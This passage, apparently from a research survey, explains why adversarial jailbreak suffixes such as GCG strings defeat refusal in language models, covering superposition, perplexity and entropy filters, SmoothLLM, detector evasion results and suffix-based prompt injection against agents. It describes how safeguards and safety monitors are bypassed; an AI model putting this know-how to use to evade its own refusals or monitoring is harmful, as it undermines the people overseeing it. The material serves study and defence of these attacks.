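### Order, weights and nonlinear layers

A sum of embeddings would be the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Language models distinguish the two sentences because they also use each token's position. If a suffix worked purely as a sum, its tokens would work equally well in any order, but *Talking Nonsense* found that rearranging them stopped most of the prompts from working.

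Each attention head computes its own weights, and computes new ones for every later position, so two neighbouring template tokens may draw on different parts of the suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the flow of information from the suffix to the last chat template tokens and reports that this flow seems to matter a good deal.

The view also omits the components that work on each position between attention steps. Unlike a weighted sum, these are nonlinear, so transforming two vectors and adding the results can give a different answer from transforming their sum. For example, one such component might take a vector $(a, b)$ and output $a + b - 3$ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. It would output 0 for both $(2.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 2.5)$, so the outputs would add up to 0, but it would output 1 for the vectors' sum, $(2, 2)$.

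In a transformer, the first layer's nonlinear components change each suffix token's contribution before attention in later layers adds the contributions together. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* found that, in four safety classifiers related to BERT, the signal of a GCG suffix formed in early nonlinear components at the suffix positions before attention carried it elsewhere. Adding up the raw embeddings would therefore have missed the step that created the signal in these models. Chatbots may work differently, since classifiers do not write replies.

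### Soft prompts that look like unrelated text

Soft prompts are the clearest evidence that a model can respond to vectors in a way no reader of the text would expect. A search can place a soft prompt's vectors anywhere in the embedding space, so to read one as text, researchers usually replace each vector with the nearest token.

Khashabi and colleagues suspected that this reading could be almost arbitrary. They tested this on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, using five classification tasks, including labelling film reviews as positive or negative and sorting news reports by topic. They kept the model's weights fixed and optimised only the soft prompt.

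They also collected 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection that included computer code. For each text, they looked for a soft prompt that performed the task while its nearest tokens spelled out the unrelated text. The search minimised

$$\text{task loss} + \gamma \times \text{distance},$$

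where the distance is the average squared distance between the soft prompt's vectors and the embeddings of the unrelated text. The number $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how much the distance counts. For comparison, they ran the same search with $\gamma = 0$, which left the vectors free to go anywhere.

| Task | Accuracy with free vectors | Accuracy near unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
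| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The last column shows the word overlap between the nearest-token reading and the unrelated text. An overlap of 94% generally meant that one word was different. One soft prompt matched its unrelated text perfectly, reading as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts, and it sorted news reports with 89.2% accuracy. Another read exactly as a line of code for keeping a number within limits, and it graded film reviews about as well as the free vectors did.

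Texts that described the task correctly had no advantage. When Khashabi and colleagues kept the vectors close to an accurate description of each task, accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% relative to the free vectors, compared with 1.5% for the unrelated texts. The effect depended on having enough tokens, and with only four the overlap stayed below 60%. The effect was also stronger in larger models. In the review task, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

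The printed examples are weak evidence that some link between text and task survived. Where a word read from a soft prompt differed from the unrelated text, it often suited the task. "Terrible" appeared in soft prompts for grading reviews, and "Category" in one for sorting news. These are only a few selected cases.

Khashabi and colleagues gave two reasons for the mismatch. Every token is the nearest token to infinitely many vectors. The vectors also pass through many layers, which can turn a small difference between two vectors into a large difference in the output. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that changing a prompt's vectors can also change the behaviour of safety-trained chat models, even when the changes are too small to alter any vector's nearest token.

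### What soft prompts imply about real tokens

An adversarial suffix does not have this freedom. Each of its tokens enters the model as an exact row of the embedding table, so converting the vectors back into text returns the same suffix. The experiments with soft prompts therefore show that the space around the embeddings contains many vectors with useful effects, and that the nearest tokens are a poor guide to what those vectors do, but not that a bracket itself can carry a hidden instruction.

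The results help explain why early attempts to turn continuous solutions into text worked poorly. If a soft prompt's effect comes from its offset from the nearest tokens, rounding to those tokens removes the effect. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) makes use of this difficulty by replacing a developer's confidential instructions to a model with a soft prompt that does the same job but is nearly impossible to read as text.

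Khashabi and colleagues also considered using gradients to find an input that made a model answer "Joe Biden". They expected the input to be neither fluent nor descriptive of Joe Biden, though they argued for this without testing it. GCG later produced something close to this with a different target. AutoPrompt and GCG provide stronger evidence about real tokens, because their strings changed the models' behaviour using only the embeddings of real tokens. These results show that some combinations of real embeddings have effects that a reader would not predict, but not what those combinations have in common inside the model.

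### Superposition

One proposed answer comes from research on how neural networks store information. In this research, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a model represents as a direction in its vector space. The further a vector extends in that direction, the stronger the feature. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all at right angles, but language models seem to represent far more features than that. They can do so if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

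The overlap has a cost. If features with directions $v_i$ are active at strengths $a_i$, the model's vector is their weighted sum $h$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

for directions of length 1. The first term is the real strength of the feature. The remaining terms are interference, the false signal from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$.

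A feature that stands for "the user is allowed to see this" might overlap by 0.05 with each of many unrelated features. An ordinary sentence might activate three of those unrelated features at strength 1, producing a false reading of 0.15. This would have no effect if the next layer filtered out readings below 0.3. A string that activated twenty of them at the same strength would produce a reading of 1, as if the permission feature were fully active, although nothing in the text mentioned permission.

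If the twenty features never occur together in the training text, their combined interference never causes an error there, so training does little to prevent it. An optimised string can mix tokens from code, Portuguese and punctuation, and so might activate combinations of features that ordinary writing never does. This explanation, the superposition hypothesis about suffixes, makes the vague idea of a "combination of vectors" testable because it predicts which combinations should work.

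*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how such overlaps arise by training very small networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When most features were absent most of the time, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Features that often occurred together tended to be stored at right angles, while those that never did tended to point in opposite directions, so that activating one produced a negative reading on the other. A suffix might also exploit these opposing directions, by activating something that lowers the reading of "this request is harmful", but the paper did not study language models.

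It did test the small networks against adversarial inputs. The researchers altered each input by up to 10% of the average input's size, in the direction that did the most damage. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were "hesitant to speculate" about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, and noted that such examples also have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

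### Evidence from small networks and image classifiers

Later work, mostly on images, has strengthened the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. Training networks on attacked inputs to make them robust also reduced superposition, so each affected the other.

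They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they relied on indirect signs. One was the number of features an image activated, which they estimated with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's vectors into separate features. In the last stage of the classifier, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images altered by a strong attack activated 351. A weaker attack barely changed the number.

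Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial changes to images look like noise because an attack increases the activation of many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. The same explanation would also fit a suffix made of unrelated fragments, but they did not test it on text.

Stevinson and colleagues made more exact predictions. They built a small classifier in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between classes, and compared that attack with the one a gradient search found. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the network had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

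They also studied whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different starting points. When the input features were independent of one another, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When a strong pattern governed which features occurred together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. This could help explain why some suffixes transfer between chatbots that learned from similar text. Kolter also thought shared training data was the most likely reason for transfer, though he had no experiment to support it.

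In image classifiers, the overlaps predicted many of an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that changed "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On a set of images with ten classes, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the researchers forced the classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

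Wilkinson and Anley give the closest parallel to the two-dimensional example in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and forced it to compress its features into two dimensions. The features for 5 ended up between those for 3 and those for 0. When they overlaid patterns for a 3 and a 0, the two contributions added up to a vector in the direction of 5, and the network classified the result as a 5 with high confidence. A parallel branch of the same network, without the compression, gave 3 as its top answer, but only weakly.

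### The case for language models

Small networks and image classifiers differ greatly from a chatbot that refuses a request. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) provides more relevant evidence by testing language models, where it describes this kind of vulnerability as largely overlooked. It manipulates features that are unrelated in meaning to a target feature but interfere with it, and reports that such interference carries over between models. This supports the premise that unrelated features can affect one another in language models, but does not show that a GCG suffix overcomes refusal in this way.

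A direct test would measure the overlaps between features in a chatbot, use those overlaps to predict which tokens should weaken refusal, and check the prediction against suffixes that a search had already found. Stevinson and colleagues could do something similar for images because they could read the class directions from the classifier's last layer. The features behind a refusal have no such labels, so researchers must first estimate them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a component can respond to several features even when the network has a separate dimension for each one, so such a response does not prove superposition.

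The survey also contains a mathematical result that favours the hypothesis. If a fixed weighted sum must recover every feature to within a small error, whichever features are active, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. Twice as many active features therefore need about four times as many dimensions. A model with more than enough dimensions for ordinary sentences could have too few for a string that activated many more features. But the result is a guarantee about the worst case, and it does not show whether any string of twenty tokens reaches that case.

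Attention is a further obstacle. In the digit network, all the features were combined in one small layer. In a chatbot, they start at separate token positions, and attention has to bring them together with suitable weights before they can interfere. Wilkinson and Anley say this makes it difficult to apply their method to transformers, and they do not claim that the method explains ordinary adversarial attacks.

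Text can also combine features that rarely occur together and still be readable, as in a grammatical sentence about a penguin who audits a violin factory. If interference were enough to defeat refusal, some odd but fluent sentences should work too. Superposition could explain why strange mixtures affect a model, but to explain why they look like gibberish, we still need the fact that the loss has no fluency term. *Between the Bars* found that strings from gradient searches are far outside what a model normally encounters and yet change its internal vectors in a structured way. That is compatible with interference, but an unusual string could also produce a structured change by activating the right features directly.

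Kolter favoured an explanation of this second kind. He suggested that the strings might contain patterns that mean nothing to people but help a model predict its training text, as some invisible patterns help image classifiers. A suffix would then work because of something the model had learned, rather than because of a side effect of how the model stores what it has learned, as the superposition hypothesis holds. Transfer between models cannot show which explanation is right, because models with similar training data could share both the patterns and the overlaps.

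## 2023–2026: Perplexity filters and the test of whether suffixes must be unreadable

Most adversarial suffixes are easy to spot. Within about six weeks of GCG's publication in July 2023, two groups had developed filters that flag incoming messages whose perplexity is too high. This gave attackers a reason to look for suffixes that read normally, and their results bear on whether a suffix has to be gibberish to work.

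### Scoring whole messages

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran GCG on Vicuna-7B to produce 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt with an optimised suffix scored above 200. Some prompts still ended in the 20 exclamation marks from which GCG starts. These scored below 18 because after a few exclamation marks another is easy to predict, so a string can be meaningless to a person and still have low perplexity.

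For comparison, the two researchers scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Proper English generally scored much lower than the attacks, but some innocent prompts scored ten times higher. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and often involved code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), changing "good" to "goodd" raises the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" from 137 to 1,045. The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data was about 1,000, so a filter set there would flag the misspelled sentence.

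Length helped to separate GCG prompts from innocent prompts with extreme perplexity. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a whole request and a suffix, while the innocent prompts tended to be very short. A small classifier trained on perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in its test set, and the published scores imply almost no false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. This was a favourable test, because the training and test attacks came from the same search with the same settings. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to ordinary text.

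In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used each chat model to measure the perplexity of its own input. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so that all of those requests would pass. On five models of about 7 billion weights, at most 1% of GCG prompts got through. But the filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test collection. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many for a filter that rejects messages outright, and suggested passing flagged messages on to other checks.

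### Short odd passages in long messages

A single perplexity score for a whole message can also miss a suffix in a long message, because perplexity is a kind of average over all the tokens, and ordinary tokens dilute improbable ones. Suppose a suffix of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 10,000 and the text before it has a perplexity of 20. If that text is a 20-token request, the whole message scores about 447. If the user pastes in a long document first, so that 480 ordinary tokens come before the suffix, the score falls to about 26. A threshold low enough to catch that message would also flag a lot of innocent text.

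Jain and colleagues therefore also tried splitting each message into ten-token windows and flagging it if any window scored too high. Wherever the splits fall, at least one window lies entirely inside a 20-token suffix, so the rest of the message cannot dilute its score. This caught essentially all the GCG prompts on all five models. But it also gave ordinary instructions more chances to be flagged, and the share flagged rose to 8.9% on average, and to 16% when Guanaco was the scoring model. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* takes the idea further by judging each token separately.

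*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a perplexity filter need not add much computation, because a model produces the necessary probabilities anyway. But code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every subject. According to the paper, such a filter would probably work only against attacks that people cannot read.

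### What small edits do to a suffix

Suffixes from gradient searches are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. When they randomly changed 10% of each suffix's characters, success fell below 1% for at least one of the three kinds of edit they tried.

Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of each message and randomly edits each copy. The model answers every copy, and a judging program decides whether each answer complies with a forbidden request. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers whose verdict matches the majority. It edits the whole message because it cannot detect where a suffix might begin.

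Voting across several edited copies makes the defence much stronger than editing a single copy. Suppose a suffix has a 20% chance of still working in each copy, independently of the others. With ten copies, it must work in at least six to win the vote, which happens about 0.6% of the time. In the experiments, replacing random characters in more than six copies brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both models. With only two copies and 10% of characters replaced, 13.9% of attacks still succeeded on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The Vicuna figure is surprisingly high if single edited suffixes almost always fail. The judge may be part of the reason, because Robey and colleagues found that some judges count a reply complaining of unrelated words and symbols as a success.

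Robey and colleagues also derive a formula for the chance that SmoothLLM stops an attack. It assumes that a suffix fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters have changed, and works otherwise. Real suffixes may not have such a sharp threshold, so the formula is more useful for choosing the number of copies and edits than as a guarantee.

The edits harm ordinary messages too. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical common sense, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence used 20 copies of each question with 5% of the characters edited. A variant avoids much of this loss by answering the original message when the vote shows no problem. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording messages while preserving their meaning, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise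 to the embeddings instead of editing characters.

Jain and colleagues tested two other ways of disturbing a suffix. When ChatGPT paraphrased each message before Vicuna received it, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. They also changed how the tokenizer split the text without changing any characters. This reduced success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not help on a third model, Falcon. Because the text itself was identical, some of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco must have depended on the exact tokens. The experiments by Zheng's team with unusual splits showed that ordinary questions are less sensitive to such changes.

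These results are evidence against the idea that gibberish works by confusing the model, because an edited suffix is at least as unreadable as the original but usually fails. A GCG suffix seems to depend on a particular combination of tokens, whereas a model can often understand an ordinary sentence despite a few typos.

The suffixes are less fragile than the "10% of characters" figure suggests, because changing that many characters alters a much larger share of the tokens. Suffixes for Llama 2 averaged 95 characters, so 10% means nine or ten edits. Spread at random over GCG's usual 20 tokens, those edits would hit seven or eight of them, and a changed character usually turns a token into one or more different ones. GCG also scored only the exact string, so it did not select for suffixes that survive edits, and sturdier ones might exist.

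### Suffixes that read normally

Unreadability alone does not make a suffix work. Researchers can test whether it is necessary by optimising suffixes for fluency as well as compliance and checking whether any still work.

Jain and colleagues made an early attempt to get suffixes past perplexity filters by adding perplexity to GCG's objective. As they gave perplexity more weight, the success rate quickly fell below that of requests with no suffix. With a light weight, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-message filter and succeeded 32% to 52% of the time, depending on their length, but only 17% to 32% of them passed the windowed filter. Guanaco complied with 31% of the requests without a suffix, so the success rates overstate the suffixes' effect. Jain and colleagues concluded that the text search methods of 2023 could not find suffixes that both had low perplexity and worked as attacks,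 and said that this might change quickly or not at all.

Other groups soon got better results with different methods. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that, because of filters, new attacks in practice had to have low perplexity.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared 1,012 attacks, 200 from GCG and the rest from four newer methods, with 1,012 innocent prompts. They chose the innocent prompts so that their perplexities followed the same distribution as those of three of the newer methods. On six chat models, whole-message perplexity separated attacks from innocent prompts with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

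Alshaalan and Rodrigues arranged this result by matching the prompts on perplexity. They could do so because enough innocent prompts have perplexities as high as those of the fluent attacks. Half of the innocent prompts came from a multilingual collection, and text in languages other than English can score high, so a match does not mean that a suffix reads like polished English. They describe these attacks as able to jailbreak safety-trained models while staying fluent, but they measured detection and give no success rates.

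If readable suffixes can work, then a suffix doesn't have to be gibberish to succeed, and gibberish is what a search usually produces when it ignores fluency. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of how rare fluent strings are, because a search that rewards fluency can still find the few that work.

Requiring fluency makes at least some methods less effective. GCG already needed a lot of computation, with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations in Jain and colleagues' experiments, and within that budget it lost most of its success when it also had to optimise for fluency. Working suffixes may be scarcer among readable strings, or GCG may be poor at optimising for two goals at once. The newer methods suggest that the search was at least part of the problem, but they do not show that readable suffixes are as common or as easy to find as unreadable ones.

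A harder objection is that readable and unreadable suffixes might work for different reasons. A fluent suffix could work through its meaning, as a handwritten jailbreak does when it sets up a role for the model to play. The fluent attacks would then show that a suffix can be readable, but they would not explain how the brackets and code fragments in a GCG suffix affect the model.

### Detecting suffixes without relying on readability

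Even fluent suffixes tend to leave a statistical trace. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it. The detector first takes the typical entropy of the developer's fixed instructions, which precede every user's message. For each token of the message, it then computes $Z_t$, the amount by which the entropy exceeds that typical level (in units of its usual spread), and updates a running total:

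$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Six tokens at $-0.5$ cancel an isolated spike of 3 and bring the total back to zero. Twenty tokens at $+0.5$ bring the total to 10, although none of them stands out individually.

On the matched prompts, this method's F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the messages it flagged were attacks, and in those the alarm fell inside the suffix. A running total of perplexity scored higher on that model (0.87 compared with 0.82), so the advantage over windowed filters came mainly from adding up small deviations.

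Developers can also train a separate model to screen messages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, on 17,297 messages that included 724 suffix attacks. The first version caught 85% of the attacks, and 77% of its alarms were correct. The second caught 67%, and 81% of its alarms were correct. Some of the suffixes had also been optimised against Llama Guard, which made the test harder. Derya and Sunar (2026) argue in *Revisiting JBShield* that classifiers of this kind cannot detect meaningless suffixes. That seems too strong, since both versions caught most of the attacks, probably because the forbidden request still appears in plain words before the suffix.

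A third group of defences uses the model's internals. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) used the residual stream to detect attacks, partly because perplexity filters miss readable ones. Other researchers have tried to suppress the unusually strong influence that suffixes have on attention.

Derya and Sunar show how much the results of such detectors depend on what the attacker knows. An earlier detector, JBShield, reportedly stopped every GCG-based attack on Llama-3-8B. When Derya and Sunar designed attacks specifically against JBShield, up to 53% succeeded. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how closely the model's internal vectors align with a direction associated with refusing. It does this at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt, and flags prompts whose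 numbers are far from those of both harmless requests and plain harmful ones.

The new detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 against the attacks that had defeated JBShield, without learning from any examples of attacks. When Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's goals of weakening the signal for refusal and keeping that signal looking normal. The designers ran these tests themselves, and JBShield's results also looked excellent until someone else attacked it.

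### Suffix attacks on recent models

GCG still works on small open models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the replies and found average success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3% for coding prompts. The paper concludes that larger models are harder to attack, but these three models also differ in developer and training. Judging replies by their opening words gave much higher success rates than using GPT-4o, so older figures based on opening words may be too high.

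*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested whether GCG strings made on one open model, Qwen3-4B, would work on other models. The strings were used for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The test used 20 task pairs on which the strings had already worked against Qwen3-4B. On three larger Qwen3 models, about 22% to 36% of attempts succeeded. Strings made to work across tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

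These rates are far lower than many that Zou's team reported for commercial chatbots in 2023, but the tasks were different, so comparing the figures does not show a trend. Low transfer could mean that the newer models resist such strings, that a filter catches them, or that strings made on Qwen3-4B depend on features of that model family. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers had no access to the closed models' weights and could not run the search on them directly. Neither evaluation includes any model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026.

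## 2023–2026: Whether the strings carry meaning for the model

A string that works on one model and fails on others may depend on a quirk of that model's weights, while one that works on many models more likely contains something they all learned from text. Image-recognition researchers had argued over the same two explanations for years before GCG appeared, and researchers studying text now use their terms, "bugs" and "features".

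### Bugs and features in image recognition

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced such images to "non-robust features", which are patterns in the training data that predict the right label but are easily disturbed by small changes and make no sense to people. On this view, a classifier that relies on such a pattern has learned something true about its data, and an attack works by changing the pattern.

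The main evidence came from training new classifiers on adversarial images. Suppose an attack alters a picture of a dog so that a classifier labels it "cat", and researchers add it to a new training set with that label. To a person the label is wrong, and only the altered pattern connects it to the picture. According to the summary in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), classifiers that learned only from adversarial images still did well on new natural ones. Removing such patterns, called non-robust features, from training images made classifiers harder to attack but less accurate. Separate classifiers that learn from similar pictures would pick up the same patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

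*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that the theory leaves out attacks that use no pattern in the data. It calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Both kinds of attack can exist, so a string of text might also work partly through learned patterns and partly through such blind spots.

Text complicates the comparison because a string of junk can contain ordinary words. A model that responds to the word "soil" in a row of brackets is using something people can also read, which differs from the features Ilyas and colleagues described, which people cannot interpret. Several of the experiments below show that models extract content from unreadable strings, and in each case it matters whether a person could have found the same content.

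An early attempt to apply the features view to text measured distances between vectors. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that universal triggers lay close to the racist sentences the search had aimed for, and also to racist sentences it had never used. The paper suggested that the model receives a meaningful hostile input where a person sees gibberish. The closeness to the unused sentences is more interesting, since the search had not aimed for them. But closeness is weak evidence of shared meaning, because Khashabi's team had already found soft prompts that lay close to one text while performing an unrelated task.

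### Strings that imitate a readable prompt

A more direct method is to compare how a model responds to two prompts. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues searched for unreadable strings that had the same effect on a model as a given readable prompt. The readable prompts were everyday instructions, so refusal played almost no part.

Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Let $p^*$ be the original prompt, $p$ the replacement, and $P(r \mid p)$ the probability that the model gives reply $r$ to prompt $p$. The distance is

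$$D(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\big].$$

To estimate the distance, a program samples replies to the original prompt, calculates how much each reply's log probability falls under the replacement, and averages the differences. If only two replies were possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the original prompt and 0.4 and 0.6 under the replacement, the distance would be $0.8 \log 2 + 0.2 \log \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. The distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

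Real distances are larger because the differences add up over the many tokens of a reply. A distance of 14 means a typical reply is about a million times less probable under the replacement. For a 100-token reply, that is a factor of only about 1.15 per token.

The first term in the formula does not involve $p$, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes the sampled replies most probable. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Vicuna-7B for each prompt and ran GCG on that objective. For comparison, they showed the same replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt.

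One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a distance of 19.4 from it, while the search's result, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", had a distance of 3.7. A person can find "aerate soil" and "ways" in this string. The comparison also favours the search, because the search optimised the same distance used to rank the results and GPT-4's question left out the word "two".

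The search's starting point made a large difference. Over 100 prompts, a search that began with arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4's guess 54% of the time, while one that began with GPT-4's guess and altered it beat that guess 92% of the time. Many of the best "evil twins", as Melamed and colleagues call their strings, therefore began as readable sentences on the right subject.

The foreign fragments were unnecessary. When the team removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, leaving only those that occur in English text, the distances did not change significantly. Penalising improbable text had a larger effect. It made the prompts more fluent, but the version without the penalty came closer to the original in 70% of comparisons. In this setting too, a search that ignores readability has a modest advantage.

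### How well the twins transferred

The team then gave 100 twins optimised on Vicuna to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original prompt. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 gave the highest of its three ratings.

| Model | Twins with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71% |
| Gemini Pro | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54% |
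| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% |

The twins did slightly better on Gemini Pro than on Vicuna, the model that produced them, and nearly as well on most other models. A quirk of Vicuna's weights can't easily explain this. But the searches for these twins all began with GPT-4's readable guesses, so the models may have been responding only to words left over from those guesses.

A second experiment ran searches from arbitrary starting tokens on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Twins from larger Pythia models transferred very well to smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was much worse, so shared training data is not enough to guarantee transfer. Strings from the small models may depend partly on crude associations that larger models do not make.

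Melamed and colleagues also suspected that only a few relevant words in each twin affected the model and that the rest was padding. To test this, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacement usually changed the model's behaviour more in a twin than in the original prompt, so the odd tokens mattered as well. Shuffling the tokens affected the twins less than the originals on Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, more on Mistral, and about equally on Vicuna.

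### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

Unlike the evil twins, which imitate a prompt, the gibberish in *Talking Nonsense* has no readable counterpart. Valeriia Cherepanova and James Zou (not the Andy Zou who led the work on GCG) used GCG to find 20-token prompts, which they call "LM Babel", that made chat models write one exact sentence. The targets came from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and AdvBench.

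The prompts worked more often on Vicuna-7B than on Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna they produced 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email sentences, compared with 40%, 29% and 20% on Llama 2. Success rates were lower for longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, the rate was 91% on Vicuna and 71% on Llama 2, but for targets of more than 22 tokens it fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama 2. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama 2's rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

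The search also succeeded less often for collections of target text with higher average perplexity, meaning text to which the models assigned lower probability, although the trend was not clear for individual sentences. It succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string of tokens.

Simple counting predicts much of this, even if the prompts mean nothing. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had exactly one reply. There are about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens and equally many random targets of the same length, so on average there is at most one prompt per target. If 30 tokens are plausible at each position, as assumed earlier, there are only about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ fluent targets. If the model's replies are always fluent, each of these targets has on average more than $10^{60}$ prompts. The effects of length and perplexity therefore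 fit the features view and the bugs view equally well.

On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occurred in the target sentence, but prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never occurred in the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". Such words probably often appeared near text of that kind in the models' training data. The search seems to have used a learned association, as the trigger "because" did for "why" questions in 2019.

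The LM Babel prompts were as improbable as random strings but slightly less disordered. Cherepanova and Zou measured conditional entropy, which indicates how hard it is to predict a token from the one before it. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for LM Babel and 12.06 for ordinary prompts, which puts LM Babel about a fifth of the way from random strings to ordinary text. The models also responded differently to the two kinds of gibberish, typically replying to random tokens that the question made no sense.

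A test on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books also points to stored knowledge. LM Babel prompts made this model state facts from the books for 36% of the targets, compared with 66% for the original model. If some of that knowledge was still in the weights, the prompts did not have to supply all the facts.

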